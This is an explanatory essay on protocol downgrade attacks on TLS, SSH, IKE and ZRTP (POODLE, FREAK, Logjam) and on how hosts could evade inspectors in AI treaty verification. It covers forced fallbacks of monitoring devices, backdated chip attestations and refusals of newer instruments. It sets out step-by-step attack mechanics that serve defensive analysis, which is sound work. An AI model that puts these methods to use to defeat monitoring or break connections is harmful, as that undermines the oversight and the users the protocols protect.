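# Downgrade and version-negotiation attacks in long-lived verification regimes

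## How old versions survive in a verification regime, and who gains from them

A downgrade attack makes a system use a weaker version or setting than it would without interference. The term comes from internet security, where two computers must agree on a protocol version, algorithms and settings before they can communicate privately. Engineers call this step version negotiation. An attacker who can push the negotiation towards an old, breakable option doesn't need to break the new one. Alashwali and Rasmussen (2018), in *What's in a Downgrade?*, classified fifteen published attacks of this kind on Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. In thirteen of them, the attacker broke one of the protocol's main guarantees outright, though this count assumes the worst case for attacks that nobody had built.

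Something similar could happen to an agreement between states. A ten-year treaty will outlast some of the instruments its inspectors start with, and the old instruments will still be around for a while after the new ones arrive.

### Hosts, inspectors and what does the checking

A verification regime is a standing arrangement for checking whether a party keeps to agreed rules. The host makes claims about what it owns and does, and the inspector checks them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how this works in nuclear safeguards. States declare the amount and location of all their nuclear material, and international inspectors then take measurements on site, keep facilities under surveillance and compare them with their declared layouts.

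Proposals for AI follow the same order. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the host declares its large-scale uses of AI chips (for instance, that it trained a model with fewer than some number of operations), and the inspector then tests the declaration. The paper assumes that the host may be lying and may be very good at it. The paper calls the two sides Prover and Verifier, but below, "verifier" means only the program or device that accepts or rejects a piece of evidence, and the inspector is the party that relies on the verifier.

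Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, acknowledge that many of the ideal tools are not yet feasible, but say that physical access to data centres can often substitute for them. If so, an AI agreement would probably begin with in-person inspections and adopt better instruments later, which means it would be changing versions from its early years.

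Such schemes often use four cryptographic tools. One is the digital signature, a number that the holder of a secret key computes from a document and that anyone with the matching public key can check. According to *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (Barker and Roginsky, 2024), a draft guideline from the US standards agency NIST, a signature gives assurance of who the document came from and that nobody has altered it, and can stop the signer from successfully denying having signed it. An AI company might sign a monthly declaration of how many chips it ran and for what.

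A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, called the file's hash, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash. A hash can therefore serve as a commitment, which fixes a record's contents without revealing them. When a training run ends, the developer computes the hash of the whole training record together with a long random number, and gives the inspector only the hash. Two years later, the inspector asks for the record and the number, recomputes the hash and checks that it matches. If the developer has swapped the record, the hashes won't match. The random number prevents the inspector from testing guesses about the record's contents in the meantime.

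An attestation is a chip's signed statement about its hardware and the software it is running. The signing key is stored inside the chip where, if the design works, the owner cannot reach it. An AI chip could report the hash of its firmware (the low-level software that starts it up), and the inspector would check that hash against a list of approved ones.

A cryptographic proof lets a host convince a verifier that a computation produced the claimed result without the verifier repeating it or, in some designs, seeing the inputs. For example, a developer might prove that the model behind a given commitment scored below an agreed danger threshold on a test, while keeping the model private. Such proofs have a small soundness error, the maximum probability that a false claim passes, which depends on the settings. If one round lets a false claim through at most half the time, twenty independent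 rounds let it through with probability at most (1/2)^20, or about one in a million. With ten rounds, the limit is about one in a thousand. A host that persuaded the verifier to accept ten rounds instead of twenty would have achieved a downgrade without changing the algorithm.

So the unit that matters is the mode, meaning one complete combination of version, algorithms and parameters. The accepted set is all the versions whose evidence the inspector still accepts on a given day, and the version floor is the oldest version the inspector will accept. Baker and colleagues point out that a host trying to avoid detection will cheat in whichever part of the regime has the lowest chance of catching it, so that the regime as a whole does no better than that part. The same reasoning carries over from parts to versions, though this is an extension of their argument. Suppose mode *m* catches a certain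 violation with probability *d(m)*, and the host may pick any mode in the set *A* that the inspector accepts. A host bent on cheating then faces a detection probability of

min *d(m)*, taken over all *m* in *A*.

As a made-up example, if the new mode catches a violation 95% of the time and the old one 30%, a regime that lets the host choose between them catches it only 30% of the time, because a host that is violating the rules will choose the old mode. Adding a third mode that catches 99% of violations doesn't change this. The rate rises only if the regime removes the old mode or stops letting the host choose.

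### Why nobody switches the old version off

Old algorithms are hard to remove, and NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* describes a typical algorithm transition as costly, slow and disruptive. Housley (2015) gives the fullest account of the reasons in *Guidelines for Cryptographic Algorithm Agility and Selecting Mandatory-to-Implement Algorithms*, written for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards. His example is the move from the hash function SHA-1 to its successor SHA-256. The specifications and code came fairly promptly, but widespread use took more than five years because vendors held the new function back for their next product release and administrators then had to change their settings. For many consumer devices, updated firmware was hard to find or did not exist.

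Old versions are hardest to remove from equipment already in place. Housley notes that high-end data-centre hardware may use special-purpose chips, so changing an algorithm can mean replacing a circuit board. His description fits an AI cluster well, though he was not writing about AI. Baker and colleagues, who were, make a similar point that verification built into the chips may require replacing insecure chips, whereas inspectors could retrofit some external devices. Changing devices that need certification before use takes longer still.

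Parties also upgrade at different speeds, and the slow ones delay the rest. Server administrators keep weak algorithms enabled because they fear that some clients would otherwise be unable to connect, and infrastructure providers would not move off SHA-1 until every potential client could. An inspector would have the same worry, with more at stake, because refusing a host's old equipment could end all monitoring of that host.

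Each website can choose when to drop an old algorithm, but in a treaty body that decides by consensus, a single objection keeps the old version in force. Baker's history suggests that it takes a serious inspection failure to overcome such resistance. Policymakers greatly strengthened nuclear safeguards after Iraq had come close to a weapon despite inspections.

Old evidence also keeps old versions in use. A commitment that a developer made in the first year of an agreement can be checked in the eighth only if somebody still runs the first year's hash function. Barker and Roginsky call this "legacy use", meaning that an old algorithm may process material it already protects but may not protect anything new. By default, software should trust such material no more than unprotected data. That rule would be severe for an archive of training records, because the inspector would have the files but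 be unable to rely on them.

The standard remedy for some of this is cryptographic agility, the ability to replace an algorithm without redesigning the system around it. Barker, Chen and colleagues (2025) define it to include replacing algorithms in software, hardware and infrastructure without interrupting operations. Agility shortens the exposure window, the time between when a version becomes breakable and when the inspector stops accepting it. It doesn't help when a party withholds consent. Housley also acknowledges that complex negotiation gives attackers openings for downgrades and that rarely used options tend to contain undetected bugs.

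### Five routes to a weaker version

An attacker positioned between two parties can alter the list of options in transit. In email, for example, a server that can encrypt announces this with a command called STARTTLS, and many servers send messages unencrypted if the upgrade fails for any reason. Alashwali and Rasmussen cite a measurement study that found evidence of corrupted STARTTLS commands, and so of unencrypted mail, at more than 41,000 mail servers. FREAK and Logjam, two well-known attacks on web connections, also altered the options.

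In a forced fallback, the attacker makes the new version fail and leaves the list unchanged. Many web browsers used to retry with an older protocol when a connection failed, so an attacker using POODLE discarded the opening message until the browser fell back. A host could do much the same to an inspector, although this is an inference and nobody has reported a case in AI. For example, a monitoring device on a cluster's network might drop out before every inspection, under an agreement that relies on the host's own logs whenever the device is down. The host could then avoid the device's monitoring without forging anything, as long as nobody could attribute the fault to it.

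In reversion, which is more open, a party that has been using the new version goes back to the earlier rule. This is easy if the earlier rule has not been withdrawn. The motive can be good. For example, Housley recounts that after researchers published BEAST, an attack on the way TLS used certain modern algorithms, many sites switched from those algorithms to older and clearly weaker ones.

A host can also decline to adopt the new version. Baker describes an older system of nuclear safeguards that focused on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, though every weapons programme involved was discovered or ended before it produced a weapon. A later supplement, the Additional Protocol, made it politically much easier to inspect suspect sites. A state can refuse to sign it and stay under the older safeguards without breaking any rule.

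In the remaining route, the host presents archival evidence that was made, or supposedly made, under an old version. Barker and Roginsky describe the basic case in a footnote: a signature purports to date from when its algorithm was still acceptable, but nobody can establish the real date. In AI verification, the danger comes mainly from keys that the host should not control. The host can always backdate documents with its own signing key, even if the algorithm is sound. But once someone has broken an old generation of chips, the host can also extract attestations from them with any content it wants, and date them to the years when inspectors trusted those chips. Barker and Roginsky allow for trusting an old signature if protected log files show that it existed, unaltered, before the algorithm lost its status. For an AI agreement, this suggests that the inspector should collect and store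 attestations as they are produced, rather than ask for them years later.

### When the attacker is one of the negotiators

An outsider can tamper with messages, but only a participant in the regime can revert to an old version or decline to adopt a new one, and internet security researchers have written comparatively little about such participants. Rescorla and Korver (2003), in *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, set out the usual assumption that the two computers at the ends of a connection are uncompromised and the attacker has nearly complete control of everything between them. They call protection against a compromised end "extraordinarily difficult", though good design can limit the damage. All fifteen attacks in Alashwali and Rasmussen's taxonomy assume an external attacker. Arkko argues in a later draft for the IETF that a threat model confined to communications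 security is becoming outdated, but most published work on downgrades still uses one.

Between distrustful states, the host may well be the party that gains from a weak version, and it also helps choose the version. The ordinary defence assumes two honest parties, who can detect an outsider's tampering because it makes their records of the negotiation differ. This is why Housley wants integrity protection for the choice of algorithm. If the host itself leaves the new version off its list, both records are authentic and complete, and comparing them shows only that the host offered an old mode.

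In some cases the host also has an easier mathematical task than an outsider. If an *n*-bit hash has no known flaw, an outsider who wants to replace somebody else's committed file must find a second file that matches a fixed hash, which takes about 2^*n* attempts. A host preparing its own commitment can vary both the true training record and a harmless-looking one until a version of each matches, which takes only about 2^(*n*/2) attempts (the birthday bound). For SHA-1, a 160-bit hash, that is about 2^160 attempts for the outsider and 2^80 for the host, and SHA-1's known weaknesses lower the host's figure further. A hash function can therefore stop protecting against the host while it still protects against everyone else.

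A host can have legitimate reasons to refuse an upgrade. It might cite any of the pressures Baker lists for nuclear negotiators, including protecting state and commercial secrets, limiting cost and disruption, preserving industrial competitiveness and respecting sovereignty. A device that intercepts traffic between AI chips might expose a model to theft, which is why Baker and colleagues call for extensive vetting of such devices. The new version may also have flaws, or a rival may have designed it to reveal more than the agreement allows. This last case is a forced upgrade, the reverse of a downgrade attack, in which a party pushes through a new version to serve its own ends.

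Baker and colleagues mention that an agreement could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate with verification, as in nuclear non-proliferation. The presumption makes sense when a host refuses to admit inspectors, but it is much weaker when a host offers an older instrument instead of the current one. Suppose, for illustration, that one host in ten is cheating, that cheats refuse a new tool 90% of the time, and that honest hosts refuse it 60% of the time because it is intrusive. A refusal then raises the probability of cheating from 10% to about 14%, which is hardly enough to justify an accusation.

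## POODLE, FREAK and Logjam: forcing a connection onto old options

The best-documented downgrade attacks are on TLS, because researchers built working versions and published every step. Three of these attacks, POODLE, FREAK and Logjam, came out between October 2014 and May 2015. In each, an attacker on the network between a browser and a website forces the connection to use an option from the 1990s and then breaks that option. All three got past TLS's existing defence against this kind of tampering.

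### The handshake up to TLS 1.2

A TLS connection opens with a handshake, which Alashwali and Rasmussen describe message by message. The client, usually a browser, sends the highest protocol version it supports, a random number and a list of cipher suites in order of preference. A cipher suite is a named bundle of algorithms, such as one for agreeing on keys and another for encrypting the data. The server chooses a version and one suite from the list, and replies with these choices and a random number of its own. It also sends a certificate containing its long-term public key.

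The two sides then perform a key exchange to establish a shared secret. With RSA, the client makes up a secret and encrypts it with the public key from the server's certificate, so that only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. With ephemeral Diffie-Hellman (DHE), each side sends a number computed from a private number, and each can then work out the same secret. The server also signs the number it sends. Either way, both sides use the shared secret to derive a master secret, and from that the keys that encrypt the traffic.

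These early messages travel unencrypted, so an attacker can edit them. The handshake therefore ends with a check meant to catch any edits. Each side uses a key derived from the master secret to compute a message authentication code (MAC) over all the handshake messages it has sent and received. A MAC is a short tag that only someone with the right key can produce. The two sides exchange their tags in Finished messages. If someone has altered the offer, the two sides' records of the handshake differ and the tags don't match.

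SSL 2.0, a predecessor of TLS, lacked this check, so an attacker could cut the list of suites down to the weakest one. SSL 3.0 added the check to prevent this. According to *A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2017), the check should ensure that a party that accepts only strong settings gets a secure connection even if the other side still supports weak ones. FREAK and Logjam both broke that guarantee.

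### Export-grade keys

The designers of SSL 3.0 and TLS 1.0 included weak suites on purpose because US rules in the 1990s restricted the export of strong cryptography. These "export-grade" suites used RSA and Diffie-Hellman numbers of at most 512 bits. According to *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019), the Diffie-Hellman sizes were meant to be breakable only by the US National Security Agency (NSA). But researchers factored a 512-bit RSA key for the first time in 1999. The government relaxed the rules in 2000, and TLS 1.1 deprecated the export suites.

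In March 2015, Adrian and colleagues scanned 539,000 encrypted websites from a list of the million most popular domains and found that 8.4% still accepted export-grade Diffie-Hellman. Export-grade RSA was more common, and internet-wide scans around the time of FREAK's disclosure found it on more than a quarter of servers offering encrypted web pages.

Operators worried about cutting off old clients, and keeping the suites seemed harmless because mainstream browsers had stopped offering them. If the final check worked as intended, a server's old options could affect only the old clients that asked for them, so operators had little reason to look for those options.

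### POODLE: making the new version fail

POODLE attacks the protocol version and doesn't involve export suites. In *This POODLE Bites*, Möller, Duong and Kotowicz (2014) call browsers' practice of retrying with an older protocol the "downgrade dance". In proper version negotiation, a client that offers TLS 1.2 may get TLS 1.0 in reply, and the final check covers both the offer and the reply. But some buggy servers failed when offered a version they didn't recognize. Browser makers worked around this by lowering the maximum version at each retry, down to SSL 3.0 if necessary.

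The browser could not tell a faulty server from an attacker who was discarding its messages. An attacker could therefore discard every handshake that offered TLS 1.0 or later and let the SSL 3.0 handshake through. Nobody had altered that last handshake, so the browser's and server's records of it matched and the final check passed. The weakness was in the browser's rule for handling failures, which the check did not cover because the rule was outside the protocol.

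Once the connection is on SSL 3.0, no choice of cipher suite can make it safe. The protocol encrypts either with RC4, which gradually leaks any secret sent many times, or with a block cipher in cipher-block chaining (CBC) mode, which POODLE exploits. A block cipher works on blocks of a fixed size, here 16 bytes, so the sender has to pad the message to a whole number of blocks. SSL 3.0 computes the MAC, adds the padding, then encrypts. ImperialViolet's *POODLE attacks on SSLv3* (2014) calls this order the wrong way around. The MAC doesn't cover the padding, and the server checks only the last padding byte, which gives the padding's length. When padding fills the whole final block, the last byte is 15 and the other 15 bytes can be anything.

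The attacker wants a cookie, the string that a browser sends with each request to show that its user is logged in. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker gets the victim's browser to run a script, for instance from an unencrypted page. The script makes the browser send requests to the target site, and the browser attaches the cookie to each one.
2. By varying the length of the web address and of the request's body, the script arranges two things. Padding fills the whole final block, and the first unknown byte of the cookie falls at the end of an earlier block.
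3. The attacker, who sees the encrypted request go past, replaces the final block with a copy of that earlier block and sends the result on to the server.
4. The server decrypts the copy as if it were padding. If its last byte comes out as 15, the server strips the block, finds the rest of the message intact and accepts it. Otherwise it strips the wrong number of bytes, the MAC fails and it rejects the request.

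Acceptance gives the byte away. To decrypt a block in CBC mode, the server runs the cipher backwards and combines the result with the preceding encrypted block, using exclusive or (⊕), a bitwise operation that cancels itself when applied twice. Let *d* be the last byte that the cipher produces from the copied block, *w* the last byte of the encrypted block before its original position, and *z* the last byte of the encrypted block before its new one. The cookie byte is *d* ⊕ *w*. The server has just shown that *d* ⊕ *z* = 15. The cookie byte is therefore

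15 ⊕ *z* ⊕ *w*,

and the attacker can read *z* and *w* off the wire. If *z* is 200 and *w* is 166, for example, the result is 97, the code for the letter "a".

Each attempt succeeds with probability 1/256, so each byte takes 256 requests on average. After a success, the script makes the address one byte shorter and the body one byte longer, which moves the next cookie byte into position. A 16-byte cookie would take about 4,096 requests on average, which the browser sends without the user doing anything. At most 16 further requests reveal the amount of padding, and from that the length of the cookie. ImperialViolet describes the attack as more practical than BEAST, an earlier attack of the same kind, because it needs less control over the format of the message.

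Turning off SSL 3.0 in either the browser or the server stops POODLE completely. For systems that could not yet turn it off, Möller and colleagues recommended that clients send a signal when they retry with an older protocol version, so that an updated server can refuse the connection.

### FREAK: a key that the client never asked for

FREAK stands for "Factoring RSA Export Keys". An RSA public key contains a large number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who can factor that number can compute the private key. The attack goes as follows:

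1. The client offers ordinary RSA suites. The attacker replaces them with an export RSA suite and passes the offer on.
2. The server, which still supports export suites, selects the export one. The attacker changes the reply back to ordinary RSA.
3. The server sends its certificate, with its strong key, and then a temporary RSA key of 512 bits, which it has signed. The attacker forwards both unchanged.
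4. The client should now break off, because an ordinary RSA handshake never includes a temporary key. Clients with the bug accepted it and used it in place of the strong one.
5. The client encrypts its secret with the weak key. An attacker who has factored that key can read the secret, derive the master secret and produce a Finished message that the client accepts.

The attacker can then impersonate the website. The client never offered an export suite, and nothing it received showed that the server had chosen one.

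Factoring a 512-bit number takes much longer than a browser will wait. But generating temporary keys takes a lot of computation, so many servers made one key and reused it until they restarted, typically days later. An attacker could download the key, factor it offline and then attack every vulnerable connection to that server until the key changed. In an early draft, Beurdouche and colleagues estimated that factoring would take weeks at most. By the published version, Nadia Heninger had factored the keys of several prominent sites within hours on rented Amazon computers. After researchers tuned the software, a non-expert could factor a 512-bit key in under four hours for $75. *[Crypto] How to crack RSA-512 on off-the-shelf hardware in 4 days* (2022) reports factoring one on a six-core desktop computer.

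The client bug came from the way programmers combine cipher suites. Each suite has its own sequence of messages, and the TLS standard leaves library developers to merge those sequences into one program. If one suite uses messages A then B and another uses C then D, a programmer may be tempted to accept "A or C" followed by "B or D". The program handles both suites correctly but also accepts A followed by D, a protocol that nobody has designed or analysed for security.

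Beurdouche and colleagues looked for such errors systematically. They generated sequences that a correct program must reject and sent them to widely used libraries. Each sequence skipped a required message, repeated one or jumped from one valid sequence into another. The OpenSSL client had bugs on 3 of 83 sequences, the GnuTLS client on none and the Mono client on 32 of 35. Six of the eight libraries they examined had serious flaws, some unnoticed for years. FREAK came from a jump in which an ordinary RSA handshake continued with a message from a different key exchange. It worked against most mobile browsers and most desktop ones, including Safari, Chrome and Internet Explorer.

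### Logjam: a signature that leaves out the suite

Logjam is a downgrade attack on Diffie-Hellman, as FREAK was on RSA, but it doesn't require a bug in the client. To illustrate Diffie-Hellman with small numbers, suppose the public values are the prime *p* = 23 and the base *g* = 5. The server picks the secret 7 and sends the remainder of 5^7 divided by 23, which is 17. The client picks the secret 3 and sends the remainder of 5^3 divided by 23, which is 10. The server then raises 10 to the power 7, the client raises 17 to the power 3, and both divide by 23 to get the remainder 14. An eavesdropper who has seen 17 and 10 would need one of the secrets to compute 14. Recovering the 7 from the 17 means solving a discrete logarithm, which is trivial when *p* is 23 but very hard when *p* is a large prime.

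In TLS, the server chooses *p* and *g* and signs them, together with its public number and the two random numbers from the opening messages. In versions up to 1.2, the signature doesn't cover the name of the chosen cipher suite. The message carrying these values also has the same format in an export suite as in an ordinary one. The attacker replaces the client's DHE offer with an export version, lets the server choose it and sign a 512-bit prime, and changes the reply back to ordinary DHE. The client receives a genuine signature on well-formed parameters. The only sign of the attack is the short prime, which browsers at the time accepted.

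The attacker then has to solve a 512-bit discrete logarithm while the client waits. This is feasible because nearly all the work depends only on the prime *p*. The best known method, the number field sieve, has four stages. The first three choose a polynomial, collect many relations between numbers with small factors, and solve a huge system of linear equations. They use only *p* and produce a table of logarithms. The last stage uses the table to find the secret behind one public number. Anyone who has built the table for a prime can reuse it against every connection that relies on that prime.

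Adrian and colleagues built the tables for two primes. For each, the first three stages took about a week and roughly 89,000 core-hours, most of them spent solving the linear equations. A single logarithm then took a median of 70 seconds on a 36-core server, or about 0.7 core-hours. The preparation thus took over 100,000 times as much computing as each later break. By 2017, better software and hardware had cut the preparation to about two days.

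Operators had rarely chosen their own primes, so tables for two primes were enough to attack most of the vulnerable sites. Of the popular sites that accepted export-grade Diffie-Hellman, 82% used a prime written into many versions of the Apache web server, and another 10% used the default prime of an Apache add-on. With both tables, the researchers could attack more than 7% of the sites in their sample. Tables for every 512-bit prime in use would have let them attack every site that accepted export-grade Diffie-Hellman, which was 8.4% of the sample, or about 45,100 sites.

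In the same scans, a modern browser connecting without interference would have ended up with a 512-bit prime on only 118 of the sites. An attacker who could break every such prime would have gained almost nothing by eavesdropping alone, but would have gained tens of thousands of sites by also editing the offer. How often parties use an old option in normal operation is therefore a poor measure of the danger of leaving it available. This should hold for inspection instruments as well, though that is an inference from web traffic.

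Seventy seconds is still long for a handshake, but an attacker had several ways to gain time. Command-line programs such as curl and git waited a long time or indefinitely. Firefox reset its timer whenever it received a TLS warning, so an attacker could keep a connection open by sending warnings. Some servers reused the same secret number across connections, for two hours with Microsoft's library, so an attacker needed to compute only one logarithm for all of them. With a speed feature called False Start, browsers sent their first encrypted request before receiving the server's Finished message. An attacker could record that request and decrypt it later, even if the handshake never completed.

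### Why the final check didn't help

In Logjam, the client records the handshake as DHE and the server records it as export-grade DHE. The Finished messages are meant to expose this mismatch, but they fail because the attacker can compute their tags. The key for the tags comes from the master secret, which comes from the Diffie-Hellman exchange that the attacker has weakened and broken. The attacker therefore computes a valid tag over the client's version of the record and sends it in the server's name.

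The check was therefore only as strong as the weakest key exchange an attacker could force, so it failed against the downgrades it was needed to detect. FREAK defeats it in the same way, using the factored RSA key. A stronger MAC would not have helped in either case, because the attacker never had to break the MAC. A signature over the choice of suite would have helped, if made with the server's long-term key, which the downgrade doesn't weaken. In TLS 1.3, the server signs the whole handshake up to that point.

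An inspection regime could make the same mistake, although none of these papers discusses one. For example, a monitoring device might report the newest mode it supports and sign that report with a key belonging to its oldest mode. Once a host can forge signatures in the old mode, it can also forge a report that the device supports nothing newer.

### Coding errors and flawed rules

Alashwali and Rasmussen's taxonomy describes each downgrade by four features, which they call vectors. The element is what the attacker downgrades, which can be an algorithm, the protocol version or the whole TLS layer. The vulnerability lies in the implementation, the design or the trust model, meaning the arrangement of parties and keys around the protocol. The method is to modify, drop or inject messages. The damage is either broken security, where the attacker defeats one of the protocol's main guarantees,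 or weakened security, where the parties use a less preferred mode that nobody can yet break.

| Attack | Element | Vulnerability | Method | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POODLE | Version | Implementation | Dropping | Broken security |
| FREAK | Algorithm | Implementation | Modification | Broken security |
| Logjam | Algorithm | Design | Modification | Broken security |

The taxonomy's label for POODLE describes only the step that causes the downgrade, not the weakness that the attacker exploits afterwards. The fallback was an implementation choice that the TLS standard didn't require, but the padding flaw is part of SSL 3.0's design.

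The DROWN attack falls under the trust model, unlike POODLE, FREAK and Logjam. In the variant that the taxonomy covers, a server with a strong 2048-bit RSA key is vulnerable because it shares that key with a server that still runs SSL 2.0. The attacker uses the SSL 2.0 server to help decrypt secrets meant for the other server. An operator could therefore disable SSL 2.0 on one machine and remain exposed through another.

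The difference between FREAK and Logjam matters most for repair. FREAK worked only against clients that broke the standard, so the remedy was to fix those clients. Logjam could work even against clients that followed the standard, so compliance testing would not have revealed the problem. The remedy was to add a rule that clients refuse short primes whatever the suite. For a treaty, the corresponding distinction would be between a host or inspector who departs from the agreed procedure and a procedure that is unsafe even when everybody follows it, and compliance audits can find only the first.

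In FREAK and Logjam, the browsers had already stopped offering export suites, which amounts to a version floor on their offers, but they didn't apply that floor to the keys and primes they received. An inspector who asks only for current evidence could have the same problem if the software that checks it still accepts the old kind.

### How far support for the old options has fallen

Software makers acted quickly once they knew of the attacks. They fixed the exploitable bugs that Beurdouche and colleagues had reported, and OpenSSL's developers rewrote the part of their library that tracks the message sequence. After Logjam, the major browsers began to reject short primes, and Chrome later dropped finite-field Diffie-Hellman in favour of the elliptic-curve variant. TLS 1.3 leaves out RSA key exchange and no longer lets a server pick an arbitrary prime.

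The new minimum was a compromise. Adrian and colleagues advised servers to use primes of at least 2048 bits but asked browsers only to refuse anything under 1024, even though they argued that a state could plausibly break 1024-bit primes. They estimated that special-purpose hardware costing about $13 million could prepare the table for one such prime in a year, but warned that such estimates can be off by a factor of ten. By their count in early 2015, an attacker with a table for a single 1024-bit prime could have broken connections to 18% of popular encrypted sites by only listening, and to 37% by downgrading connections. The 1024-bit minimum shut out academics and criminals with modest budgets, but perhaps not an intelligence agency.

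Servers sometimes use an old option without an attacker forcing them to. The same researchers studied servers for virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic between offices or from remote staff. Most selected the same 1024-bit prime even when a client offered stronger ones, so a single table would have exposed about 66% of them to passive listening. Leaked NSA documents describe large-scale decryption of VPN traffic consistent with this capability, but the researchers accept that the agency may have used other means.

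The situation in 2025 and 2026 is clearer for browsers than for servers. A browser that keeps the restrictions introduced after 2015 refuses export-grade keys, even if the server supports them. The server percentages above date from early 2015, and operators have had more than ten years to change their settings, so the figures can't be used to estimate current support. But a server or network appliance that nobody has updated since then will still accept whatever it accepted in 2015, and the old clients that connect to it remain exposed.

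## How TLS was repaired, and why the repair assumes two honest parties

Logjam stopped working once browsers rejected short primes, but this did not show that the next version of TLS would resist similar attacks. To show that, researchers first had to define downgrade resistance. *Downgrade Resilience in Key-Exchange Protocols* (Bhargavan, Brzuska et al., 2016) proposed a definition and tested four protocols against it: TLS, SSH (used for remote login), IKE (used to set up VPN connections) and ZRTP (used to encrypt internet phone calls). Most earlier proofs had examined one mode at a time or assumed that both sides allowed only strong modes, so they missed attacks that appear when one side also supports a broken mode.

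### What counts as a downgrade

In the definition, each party starts with a configuration, which lists the versions, algorithms and parameters it will use and the keys it trusts. A function called Nego takes the two configurations and returns the mode the parties would agree on if nobody interfered. If a browser and a server both prefer ordinary DHE with a 2048-bit prime, Nego returns that mode, even if the server also supports export-grade DHE.

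The definition also uses a condition called DP, for "downgrade protection", which picks out the pairs of configurations for which the analyst claims protection. Suppose a party with configuration *cfg* completes a handshake in some mode, and a matching session exists on the other side with configuration *cfg′*. The attacker has achieved a downgrade if

DP(*cfg*, *cfg′*) holds, but *mode* ≠ Nego(*cfg*, *cfg′*).

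A protocol is downgrade secure if, except with negligible probability, a protected party under attack either reaches the mode that Nego gives or doesn't complete the handshake.

Such a result is stronger when its DP demands less, since any protocol would pass if DP excluded every pair of configurations. DP can refer only to the configurations and to whether the right parties hold the long-term keys, because an attacker may influence everything that happens afterwards.

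For a protocol that meets the definition, Bhargavan and colleagues prove that only the modes the parties would have chosen on their own matter for authentication, so a weak mode further down the list does no harm. But if both parties enable a mode that is insecure in every respect, including its signatures, no cryptographic method can stop an attacker from forcing them into it.

A companion definition, negotiation correctness, requires that a party never end up in a mode that its own configuration rules out. The browsers vulnerable to FREAK violated this simpler requirement because they accepted export-grade keys without having offered export suites.

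### An offer that nobody signs

Bhargavan and colleagues illustrate the problem with SIGMA-N, a protocol they made by adding a naive negotiation step to an established key exchange called SIGMA. The step selects a Diffie-Hellman group, meaning the public values, such as the prime and the base, that both sides calculate with. A run between two parties, A and B, has four messages:

1. A sends a list of the groups it supports.
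2. B picks a group from the list and sends its choice, together with B's public number.
3. A sends its own public number and a signature over the chosen group and both public numbers.
4. B sends a signature over the same three items.

The last two messages also carry a MAC over the sender's name, made with a key derived from the shared secret.

B's signature covers the group B chose but not the list B chose from. Suppose A and B both support a strong group and a weak one. An attacker deletes the strong group from A's list. B sees only the weak group, chooses it and signs the choice. A finds the weak group on its own list and continues. Nego would have returned the strong group, so this is a downgrade, even though every signature and MAC is genuine.

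A Logjam attacker has to forge a tag while the browser waits, because the two sides' records differ. In SIGMA-N, the parties never compare the part of the record that differs, so the attacker can take as long as needed to solve the discrete logarithm and then decrypt the captured traffic. The repair is for A to sign its list and for B to sign both the list it received and its choice. If an attacker changed the list, A would see that B had signed a list that A never sent.

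Whether SIGMA-N passes also depends on what Nego is supposed to return. If the analyst treats all groups that both parties support as equally acceptable, Nego returns a set of modes, and SIGMA-N is secure as long as the signing keys are. The attacker can still choose the group, but only from those that both parties support.

### Signatures, shared secrets and whitelists

Protocol designers have protected negotiation in three ways. One is to sign all the negotiation messages with long-term keys, as SSH does. Client and server exchange lists of algorithms, and each later signs a hash that covers both lists. For SSH with public-key login, Bhargavan and colleagues prove that the probability of a downgrade is at most

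*n*²/2^*k* + (chance of a hash collision) + (chance of a forged signature),

where *n* is the number of sessions and *k* the length in bits of the random number that each side contributes. With a trillion sessions and 128-bit random numbers, the first term is about 3 in 10^15. The strength of the key exchange doesn't appear in the bound, so an attacker who could break a weak Diffie-Hellman group would still be unable to force the parties to use it. The theorem also makes no demands on the other side's list of algorithms. It does assume that the server insists on public-key login, and it doesn't cover an attacker who steers the client towards a password instead.

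Another way is to leave the early messages unprotected and authenticate them afterwards with the shared secret. TLS does this with its Finished messages, but Logjam showed that this is weak when the secret comes from the downgraded exchange. Bhargavan and colleagues conclude that TLS up to version 1.2 generally protects a client only if the client refuses every weak group and algorithm, or if the server never uses its key with a weak mode and the client knows this.

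The remaining way is to use a whitelist, so that a party proceeds only in modes it has approved in advance. Browsers were supposed to use False Start only with approved cipher suites. But the list named suites without specifying key lengths, so browsers accepted a 512-bit prime if the suite's name was approved.

IKEv2 can be downgraded even though both sides use signatures, because each side signs its own opening message but not the one it received. If the initiator offers a strong group and a 768-bit one, an attacker can delete the strong group, and the responder will sign a reply that names the weak one. The initiator signs its full offer, but the attacker can withhold that signature and log in to the responder under a different identity. To impersonate the responder, the attacker must then break the 768-bit group, which the researchers considered feasible or thought soon would be. The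 attack would fail if the responder also signed the initiator's message, but the responder would then find it harder to deny that the exchange took place.

In ZRTP, the two callers compare a short string, typically 16 bits long, that their devices compute from the session, instead of using certificates. The string doesn't cover the version negotiation, so an attacker can move both devices to an older version of the protocol and the strings will still match.

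### Patches for versions already in use

The server's signature in TLS 1.3 follows the SSH approach, but it protects only connections that use TLS 1.3, and for years most clients and servers would also support TLS 1.2. Bhargavan and colleagues found three attacks that the tenth draft of the standard still allowed. An attacker could edit the client's offer so that the server chose TLS 1.2, or exploit the way browsers retried with an older version. The attacker could also tamper with the choice of group when the server asked for a different one, because the running hash of the handshake restarted at that point. The next draft kept the hash running, which protected the choice of group, but the attacks on the version needed a different remedy.

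Browsers' retries already had a partial fix, the signal that POODLE's discoverers had recommended. *TLS Fallback Signaling Cipher Suite Value (SCSV) for Preventing Protocol Downgrade Attacks* (Moeller and Langley, 2015) standardised it. A client that retries with an older version adds a dummy entry to its list of cipher suites, which servers ignore if they don't recognise it. A server that recognises the entry must end the connection with an error if it supports a newer version than the one offered.

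The standard recommends the signal but does not require it, and Moeller and Langley warn that omitting it makes downgrade attacks possible. They accept that a client might omit it while a new version is being introduced, when a connection over the previous version may be better than none. In a server cluster with both old and updated machines, an updated machine might reject a retry that the client needed to reach an old one. Operators should therefore update the software everywhere with the new version switched off, remove any remaining old machines, and only then switch that version on.

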